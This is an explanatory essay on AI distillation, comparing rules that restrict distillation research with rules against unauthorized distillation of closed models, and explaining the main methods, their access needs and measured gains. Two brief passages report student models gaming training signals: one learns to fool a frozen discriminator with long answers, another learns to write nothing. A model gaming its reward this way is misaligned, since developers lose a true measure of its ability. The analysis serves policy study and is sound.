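# Restricting research on AI distillation methods versus restricting acts of distillation

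## What distillation is and the two things a rule could restrict

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The training signal can be the teacher's written answers, the probabilities behind those answers, or the teacher's evaluations of the student's own work. Usually the teacher is large and expensive to run, the student is small and cheap, and the developer hopes the student will acquire most of the teacher's ability.

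Google makes Gemini Flash, the fast, low-cost line in its Gemini family, by distilling larger Gemini models. Toner (2026), who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, used this example in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* to argue that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". Toner added that the major AI companies routinely distill their own best models.

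Language models read and write text as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Before it writes a token, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities. A user normally sees only the token that was chosen. The logits also show how likely the other tokens were, so a student model can learn more from them than from the text alone.

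Training a model means adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Training compute, the usual measure of a training run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in FLOP.

Who holds the weights matters a great deal for any rule. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the owner's service, often a programming interface (API) that receives questions and returns answers. The owner can monitor traffic, set terms and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machines and read its logits, and the original developer sees none of this. Distilling a closed model neither requires nor yields its weights. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, though it lets a developer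 speed up or skip some phases of building its own.

### Origins as compression

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. Training many models and averaging their predictions improves accuracy, but running all of them for a large number of users takes too much computation. Hinton and his colleagues proposed training one small model to imitate the whole group.

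They argued that a model's knowledge lies in how it maps inputs to outputs, regardless of its particular parameter values, and that the probabilities it gives to wrong answers carry much of this knowledge. An image classifier shown a BMW may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two gives a student model information about how the teacher generalizes that the label "BMW" alone does not.

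On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. These networks were tiny by present standards, but the result matters for drafting a rule because it shows that a student model can learn more from its teacher than the training examples visibly contain.

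For their commercial case, speech recognition, Hinton and colleagues started from a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android voice search, which got 10.9% of words wrong. Ten such models together got 10.7% wrong, and so did the single model distilled from them.

The idea is older than the term "distillation". *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, credits Hinton and colleagues with the term and lists earlier work under other names, including "model compression" from 2006. The meaning has since widened. According to Toner, one common use of distillation today is to prompt a language model for large volumes of text and train a different model on it. This doesn't require logits, and the student doesn't have to be small. A statute that defined distillation as compression, in the 2015 sense, would miss much of what governments now worry about.

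### A method and an act

A rule could restrict the methods of distillation or particular acts of it.

A method is general knowledge about how to use a teacher's output to train a better student, and it works on any teacher that gives the right kind of output. It is also short. Toner said the secrets of model training often amount to a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers carry them between companies and countries when they change jobs. Nobody can take back a method once it is published, and the 2015 paper has been free to read for more than a decade.

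An act of distillation is an event with a particular teacher, student, dataset, place and date. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, Johnson (2026) reported in July that a senior White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote up their own act of distillation. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes their work and carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

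An act of distillation involves particular companies, models and dates, so outsiders can check an accusation against them. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory published in September 2026 by three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), matches Chinese companies to the US models they allegedly distilled. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. This does not disprove the accusation, but a legal case about an act of distillation would depend on such details.

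New methods and worrying acts can occur together, but they often do not. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an example of both, in which developers use a closed US model to grade their student model's attempts at hard problems and then train the student on the grades. This practice has joined older ones, such as collecting the teacher's reasoning. In the table below, an "act of concern" means using a closed model without its owner's permission to build a foreign rival, which the US government objects to.

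| | No act of concern | Act of concern |
|---|---|---|
| New method | Google researchers invent a technique and try it on Google's own speech models (Hinton and colleagues) | A developer uses a rival's closed model, without permission, to grade its student's work (CNAS) |
| Old method | Google distills its larger Gemini models into Flash (Toner) | Companies collect answers from closed models across millions of requests and train competitors on them (NSA, CISA and FBI) |

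A research restriction applies to the top row and an act restriction to the right-hand column. A research restriction would come a decade too late to prevent mass collection of answers by an old method. An act restriction would not have covered Google's work in 2015, because the company owned both teacher and student and wronged nobody, even though later campaigns drew on the knowledge that work produced.

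The table's two columns overlap in practice. Toner noted that academics commonly distill commercial models in their research, and that most people in the field accept this so long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. The Shanghai team were academics who published openly, but their student was a commercial company's model. Testing a new distillation method also means training a student on a teacher, so every experiment is a small act of distillation. A badly drafted restriction on acts would therefore restrict research by accident.

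### Where each restriction comes from

Proposals to restrict research come from people who want to halt frontier AI altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Such a cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The draft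 treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, a step Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

Their concern is with training methods in general, but distillation poses a particular problem for a compute cap. A student model can be trained with little compute because the large training run was already done to produce the teacher. The draft treaty would let existing models keep running, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 that had already exceeded 10^24 training FLOP by mid-2025. Strong teachers would therefore remain available after the cap took effect, and better distillation methods would make the models trained under it more capable. Similarly, the US agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that they allege the company took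 from US models.

The push to restrict acts of distillation comes from the United States government and the companies whose models it wants to protect. Early in 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published evidence that Chinese firms were distilling their models. Anthropic's evidence was the most detailed. According to Toner's summary, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In April the White House accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo, and a House committee advanced a bill to penalize those responsible. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would create a public list of them and authorize sanctions against them. Another bipartisan bill, on federal guidance for countering distillation, followed in October.

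None of this targets the technique. CNAS defines adversarial distillation by unauthorized access and who the resulting model is for, a definition that would fit any training method. The three agencies call distillation "legitimate and useful" in the same sentence where they condemn the campaigns. According to AsiaOne, when US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but committed to nothing concrete. Distillation itself remains legal, and on paper the two governments agree about the method but disagree about the acts.

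### Three aims

These proposals have three aims: to stop AI capability from growing, to stop it from spreading, and to protect the owners of models. People often conflate these aims, but a rule that serves one may do nothing for another.

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI capabilities from growing, so it makes no difference to them whose model is the teacher or whether the owner consented. They worry as much about a company distilling its own models as about a rival doing so, if the result is a more capable system. Distilling its own models can give a company such a system. CNAS describes a cycle in which a developer distills what one model gained late in its training into the early training of the next, which then starts from a higher base.

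The aim of stopping spread is to control who ends up with the capability. CNAS wants to keep it from China's military and security services. AsiaOne points out that distillation could undercut US limits on chip sales, since a developer short of chips can draw on work American chips have already done. The White House memo also includes a safety concern, that copied models lose the safeguards of the originals, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

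Restricting acts of distillation could achieve more or less depending on how much distillation helps Chinese companies keep up, and accounts of that conflict. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Toner's position seems safer, since nobody outside the companies has the data to measure how much distillation helps.

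Protecting model owners is a matter of property and contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. On this view, whether an act of distillation is acceptable depends on whether the model's owner permits it.

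The aims differ when a model's owner permits distillation. Suppose a US company sold a Chinese developer a license to distill its best model. The company would have no complaint, and the deal would fall outside CNAS's definition, which requires unauthorized access, but the capability would spread just as far. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes a real example, GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. By distilling it, Moonshot seems to have taken nothing that OpenAI had not already given away, though someone who cares only about spread might still object.

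An act restriction that ended every campaign the agencies describe would satisfy the owners and slow the spread, but US companies could still distill their own models and look for better ways to do it. Scher and colleagues would consider that almost no restriction. A research restriction that froze distillation methods at today's level would slow one source of growth, but all of those campaigns could continue with the methods they already use.

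## How the main distillation methods work and what each needs from the teacher

Distillation methods differ in how much access to the teacher they need, which largely determines whether a model's owner can block them without a law. The simplest methods need only the text that the owner of a closed model sells to every customer. Others need the teacher's probabilities or weights, which the owner can withhold. Self-distillation can work without an outside model.

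Each method lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the student's predictions are from the training signal. In the formulas below, c is the context (the prompt and the text so far), p(a | c) is the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and q(a | c) is the student's. Logarithms are natural.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers

A developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves its answers and trains the student to predict them one token at a time. The loss for one answer is

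L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position t. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore changes the student most where it would probably have written something else.

Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning or sequence-level distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used. *SODA* (2026) treats it as the default for models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose owners provide only generated text. The Shanghai team used it with their 10,750 examples, and larger runs use the same method. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 prompts with answers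 from a larger reasoning model.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A student trained on those steps sees many worked examples of how to break a problem down, so Ma and colleagues consider the steps a richer signal than the answers alone.

One drawback of text as a training signal is that it mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) discusses students that learn to operate websites. They need the teacher's decision about which button to click, but they also have to learn its tone and wording, and a small model has little capacity to spare for that. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in chat models. A student fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's answers reused more of the teacher's short word sequences than a student trained with the paper's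 own method, but its answers got lower grades.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In logit matching the student learns from the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. The usual loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Distillation traditionally uses the forward divergence, averaged over every position in the training text:

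KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a | c) log [p(a | c) / q(a | c)]

Swapping the two models gives the reverse divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σₐ q(a | c) log [q(a | c) / p(a | c)]

Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table compares two possible students with the teacher.

| | tea | coffee | sand | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
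| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.204 | 0.327 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.259 | 0.211 |

For Student A, the forward divergence is 0.50 log(0.50/0.40) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.30), or 0.112 + 0.182 − 0.090 = 0.204. The reverse divergence is 0.40 log(0.40/0.50) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.45) + 0.30 log(0.30/0.05), or −0.089 − 0.122 + 0.538 = 0.327.

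Student A is closer to the teacher under forward divergence, while Student B is closer under reverse divergence. Forward divergence weights each error by the teacher's probability, so it matters a lot that Student B gives "coffee" too little probability and matters little that Student A gives "sand" too much. Reverse divergence weights each error by the student's own probability, so Student A's error on "sand" counts heavily because it would write that word three times in ten.

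The choice between forward and reverse divergence matters because a small student cannot copy a large teacher exactly. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that forward divergence makes a small model spread its probability over text the teacher would almost never write, while reverse divergence keeps it to the teacher's main answers. But *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs became less diverse as training moved toward reverse divergence, and that the best choice depended on the task.

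The same example shows what a student misses when it is trained only on the chosen token. Suppose the teacher writes "tea". Fine-tuning Student A on that word raises the logit for tea in proportion to 0.60 and lowers the logits for coffee and sand in proportion to 0.30 each, treating the two as equally wrong. Logit matching with forward divergence moves each logit in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so on the same scale tea rises by 0.10, coffee rises by 0.15 and sand falls by 0.25. Each update therefore moves the student toward rating coffee nearly as high as tea, and sand far lower.

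A developer who could see only text might still reach the same result by asking the same question many times. About half the answers would say tea and 45% would say coffee, and the average of the updates would equal the logit-matching update. Thinking Machines Lab makes the general point that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. An owner who withholds probabilities therefore makes the information harder to collect but does not remove it. The developer may need many more samples, because in long answers nearly every context occurs only once.

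#### Temperature

A confident teacher puts almost all its probability on one token, which leaves the rest too small to affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by adding a temperature, T, to the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i. T is normally 1, and higher values flatten the distribution. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities for tea, coffee and sand become 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14.

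Their example was a handwritten 2 that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, which they used in the digit test, the 3 would get about half as much probability as the 2, and the 7 about 35% as much. Both probabilities are then large enough for the student to learn from.

The student trains at the same high temperature applied to the teacher's outputs, then runs at T = 1 afterward. Because a higher temperature shrinks the updates by a factor of T², developers multiply the distillation loss by T² when they combine it with ordinary training on correct answers. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, which an earlier group had done directly.

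Not all of this extra information helps. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured divergence between larger and smaller models in the Qwen and Gemma families. Much of it came from common tokens such as "a" and "the", in places where neither model was likely to write them. When a student trains on the full distribution, much of the training may go toward matching the probabilities of these unlikely tokens. Some developers therefore use only the teacher's few most likely tokens.

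#### Access

Logit matching requires the teacher's full probability distribution at each position. In its standard form, it also requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens. If one model treats "coffee" as a single token and another splits it in two, their probabilities describe different events. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews several ways around the mismatch, all of which lose precision or cover only some cases. One method regroups the teacher's probabilities by the bytes that make up the text, but in one coding test it ruined the student's indentation until the researchers excluded whitespace from training.

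Closed models rarely meet these requirements. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, early commercial services widely offered token probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them because they help others extract a model. Some methods also train the student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. These methods need the teacher's weights, so they work only when the teacher is the developer's own model or an open-weight one.

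### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning and standard logit matching both train the student on text it did not write, but once deployed, the student has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a context its training did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

Robotics researchers had met the same problem in imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps (T is not temperature here). Over 50 steps, an error rate of 1% could mean up to 25 mistakes, compared with an expected half a mistake if errors did not compound.

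DAgger starts with demonstrations by the expert. The learner trains on these and then acts for itself, while the expert labels every situation it reaches with the correct action. Those labels are added to the dataset, and the learner trains and acts again, repeating the cycle. The method was tested on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. With DAgger, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert knows how to recover from the learner's errors.

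Agarwal and colleagues brought this idea to language models, with the teacher as the expert. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position, without writing anything.
3. The developer averages the divergence between teacher and student over all positions.
4. Training adjusts the student to lower that average, treating the answer itself as fixed.

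They called the general version GKD, for generalized knowledge distillation. It mixes the student's answers with existing text:

L = (1 − λ) × (divergence on existing text) + λ × (divergence on the student's answers)

Setting λ to 0 gives logit matching and setting it to 1 gives fully on-policy training. Developers usually fine-tune the student first, because the teacher's corrections are useful only if the student already writes reasonably well.

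Gu and colleagues applied reverse divergence to whole answers. A student's choice of token affects everything it writes afterward, so they gave each token credit for all the text that followed:

Rₜ = Σₛ log [p(yₛ | cₛ) / q(yₛ | cₛ)], for every position s from t to the end

Training then makes tokens with a high R more likely. In practice, the estimates were noisy, the formula favored short answers so strongly that students learned to write nothing, and small students found repeated phrases that the teacher rated highly. To steady training, the method calculates the next-token part exactly, divides the rest by the length of the remaining text, and draws each token from a mix of 20% teacher and 80% student.

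Thinking Machines Lab's version is simpler. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probability p for each token the student wrote. The reward for each token is log p − log q, where q is the student's own probability for it. In the tea example, Student A gets +0.22 for writing "tea", +0.41 for "coffee" and −1.79 for "sand". The average, weighted by how often Student A writes each word, is −0.327. This is the negative of its reverse divergence, so raising the average reward brings the student closer to the teacher.

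One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as arithmetic. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt. The teacher gave the lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed naturally from that reasoning. The scores therefore located the error, which marking the answer right or wrong would not have done.

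The method needs only one number per token from the teacher, but that number carries less information than the full distribution. A low score for "sand" doesn't indicate what to write instead. As Song and Zheng explain, suppressing a token raises the logits of the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. Student A would shift more toward tea than toward coffee, even though its probability for coffee is further below the teacher's.

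The simpler method also doesn't count a token's effect on later tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the method's updates are correct on average for each position considered separately, but generally biased for the answer as a whole. Thinking Machines Lab accepted this limitation because it saw no improvement from counting later tokens.

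#### When the teacher is a poor guide

Thinking Machines Lab calls its reward "unhackable" because a high score always means that the teacher assigns the text a high probability. But the reward is only as good as the teacher's scoring of the student's text. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from the same small Qwen student. On math, larger Qwen teachers scored the wrong answer as closer to their own distribution than the right one for 35% to 39% of prompts. On SuperGPQA, a general knowledge test, this happened for 60% of prompts with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The scores are summed over all tokens, so differences in length may explain part of the result, but a bigger teacher does not guarantee better guidance.

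*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, gives two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The teacher and student must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student did not encounter in its earlier training, not just a higher test score.

Even so, on-policy distillation has moved quickly into commercial use. The developers of the Chinese model families Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 use it in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into a usable product.

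### On-policy training with a text-only teacher

A closed model that returns only text cannot score a student's tokens in this way. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that a substitute must recover useful guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to answers the current student writes.

Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, did this with a third model called a discriminator. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts and trained the discriminator to give those answers higher scores than the student's. The student then trained to raise its own scores. If D is the discriminator's score, its loss for one pair of answers is

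L = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69, and it falls as the teacher's answer pulls ahead. As the student improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead of updating it, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

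They collected the teacher's answers once, before this contest began. Everything after that ran on their own machines, so the provider would have seen the same requests as for ordinary fine-tuning and could not have worked out from them which method the answers were for.

Other methods turn the teacher's text into explicit grading criteria. One, described by Song and Zheng, compares the teacher's and student's answers to a prompt, writes a scoring guide from the differences and rewards the student for meeting it. A developer can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts directly, the practice that CNAS reported. Direct grading requires new requests to the teacher throughout training, because the student keeps producing new attempts.

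### Self-distillation

A model often does better with a worked solution in front of it, and self-distillation uses that advantage to train the same model to manage without one. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the example of finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the problem and a reference solution that arrives at 14. It reads the student's attempt and computes next-token probabilities at each position. If s is the solution, the loss is

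L = Σₜ KL( q(· | s, cₜ) ‖ q(· | cₜ) )

The dot stands for all possible next tokens. Training changes only the version that works without the solution. The method uses no stronger model, and the extra context can also be a failed software test or a set of instructions.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used expert demonstrations to make a model a competent teacher for itself. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the base model solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them when it saw a relevant demonstration.

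Researchers disagree about whether the student learns the content of the solution. Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one token could add to the loss, because tokens that affected only style were dominating it. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed mathematically that a very low cap reverses the effect of training. Training no longer raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favors more than the student does, and the student moves away from the teacher. A teacher that has seen the solution rarely writes "wait" or explores alternatives, so a student moving away from it thinks for longer and scores higher in math. Without the cap, students moved toward the teacher, wrote less and did worse.

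He et al. then gave the teacher solutions to unrelated problems and deliberately pushed the student away from that teacher. The student's scores rose about as much as with the correct solutions. They concluded that such teachers control how much a student thinks and do not supply knowledge.

This is strong evidence about the math results but not about self-distillation in general. The tests used 30 competition problems and three small Qwen models with the built-in thinking mode turned off, so the training may have mostly restored a behavior the models already had. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended, which it could not have worked out by thinking longer, and it learned more through self-distillation than through ordinary fine-tuning.

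The reference solutions can come from people, the developer's own models or a competitor's closed model. In the last case, the developer is also distilling the competitor's model, even though only one model appears in the formula.

### Where distillation meets other kinds of training

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempt and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. On-policy distillation follows the same procedure, with the teacher's score as the reward. *An RL View of OPD* (2026) connects distillation by reverse divergence to a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards good results and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model. Thinking Machines Lab says that switching existing software for this kind of training to distillation can take a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

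Agarwal and colleagues combined the two in a single objective, to be made as large as possible:

(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher

Training is pure distillation at α = 1 and pure reinforcement learning at α = 0, and there is no mathematical boundary between the two. A rule that treats them differently would have to choose a cutoff for α or cover any use of a teacher.

Training a student with a teacher as the judge is still distillation. The teacher grades each whole answer, and the grade is the student's reward. A grade conveys much less information than a score for every token, but this method needs only text from the teacher.

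Sometimes the judge is a simple program that checks a math answer or runs a piece of code. GRPO, a common method of this kind, compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one attempt in four is correct, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, their scores are the same, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. Developers therefore have a reason to use a teacher on the hardest problems, since it can still show where a failed attempt went wrong.

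A checker can also filter written solutions before training. In STaR, a model writes many solutions, and the developer keeps those with correct answers and trains the model on them. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. If a stronger model writes the solutions, the same procedure is ordinary distillation with a filter. The two datasets could look alike, so an inspector would need to know which model wrote the solutions to tell them apart.

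Distillation overlaps just as much with imitation learning. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers uses the same loss as fine-tuning on answers written by people. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that their form of self-distillation is also equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behavior and then trains on it. Restricting these formulas would affect much training that involves no teacher model. A rule that singles out distillation would have to depend on where the training signal came from.

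### What a closed provider can withhold

Libon and colleagues report that OpenAI returns summaries of its o-series models' reasoning instead of the original steps, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. Researchers have also proposed altering the output text so that student models learn less from it. But a provider still has to sell useful answers, which are enough for fine-tuning a student model.

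On-policy scoring requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so a service that provides probabilities only for the teacher's own answers is not sufficient. This limit doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone running one can compute its probabilities for any text.

| Method | Access needed | Can a closed provider withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written answers | Text | Not while it sells answers, though it can hide or summarize the reasoning |
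| Logit matching | Probabilities for all next tokens, usually with a shared tokenizer | Yes, and many providers restrict them |
| On-policy distillation with token scores | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Yes, by not scoring text that customers supply |
| On-policy distillation with a discriminator | Text, collected once | Not while it sells answers |
| Teacher as judge | Text, as grades or comments throughout training | Only by recognizing and refusing requests for grading |
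| Matching internal activations | Weights | Yes, by keeping the weights private |
| Self-distillation | Weights of the developer's own model, plus solutions, demonstrations or feedback | No, except for any solutions that its own model would have to write |

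## Estimating what better methods add to what the teacher already gives

If research on distillation methods stopped today, developers would keep most of what distillation now gives them, because one of its largest measured gains came from plain fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. It is far less certain how much future progress would slow. A student's ability depends on the teacher's quality, the choice and quantity of training data, and the training method. A research restriction targets the method, but many published comparisons change two of these three at once, so readers cannot tell from the headline numbers how much the method adds.

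### What plain fine-tuning achieved

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, going through the data two or three times. It did not train them with reinforcement learning, although it thought doing so could improve them substantially.

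The company also checked how far a small model could get without a teacher. It took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it had used for one of the students and trained it by reinforcement learning on math, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is a high school math competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

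| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, fine-tuned on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On AIME, fine-tuning with R1 as the teacher closed 78% of the gap between R1 and the model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Access to R1 therefore helped a lot, even with the simplest method available. The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is a better method than reinforcement learning, because only one of the two models had a teacher.

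The fine-tuning data was also cheap to create. DeepSeek reported that this took 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), or about $10,000 at the rental price it assumed. All of R1's post-training cost $294,000 at the same rental price, not including the cost of the base model.

Two things limit how far the result generalizes. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read its full reasoning, whereas a company distilling a closed model may get only summaries. The result also depended on which model was fine-tuned. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same samples, scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen model less than half its size.

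### Whether on-policy distillation saves compute

Alibaba's Qwen team made the best-known case for a newer method, on-policy distillation, in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team took an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on teachers' answers and trained one copy further by reinforcement learning and another by on-policy distillation.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
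|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The distilled copy did better with a tenth of the GPU-hours. But again only one copy had a teacher, and the report does not say that the 1,800 hours include any of the teacher's training. The team also argued that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. The share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning changed neither figure. Each year's test has 30 problems, so each rise is one problem.

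Thinking Machines Lab made a larger claim from its own experiments. According to *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the lab reported that on-policy distillation needed 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning, and took this to mean 50 to 100 times less compute. The lab did not report separate GPU-hours for the two methods.

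Liu and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, tested the claim by counting FLOP. GRPO uses about 10Nₛ FLOP for each token generated by a student with Nₛ parameters: 2Nₛ to generate the token, 2Nₛ to recompute its probability and 6Nₛ to update the model. On-policy distillation uses another 2Nₜ for a teacher with Nₜ parameters to score the token. For a 4-billion-parameter student, GRPO therefore uses about 40 billion FLOP per token, and distillation from a 32-billion-parameter teacher uses about 104 billion. The student must learn about 2.6 times as much per token from distillation as from GRPO for the two methods to be equally compute-efficient.

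Distillation from an outside teacher usually did worse than GRPO. In one coding experiment, GRPO brought the student to 46.4% after 0.6 × 10^18 FLOP. The best score with an 8-billion-parameter teacher was 36.7%, after 45.7 × 10^18 FLOP, and with a 32-billion-parameter teacher it was 28.7%, after 68.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The distilled students also wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit, so each step took more compute. The researchers varied nine settings to find a fairer setup for distillation. It beat GRPO only when the student wrote one answer per problem instead of eight, and only in math.

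They also selected the problems that should have favored distillation most, those the student failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO gets very little training signal from such problems, but it still did better than distillation on new problems of the same kind.

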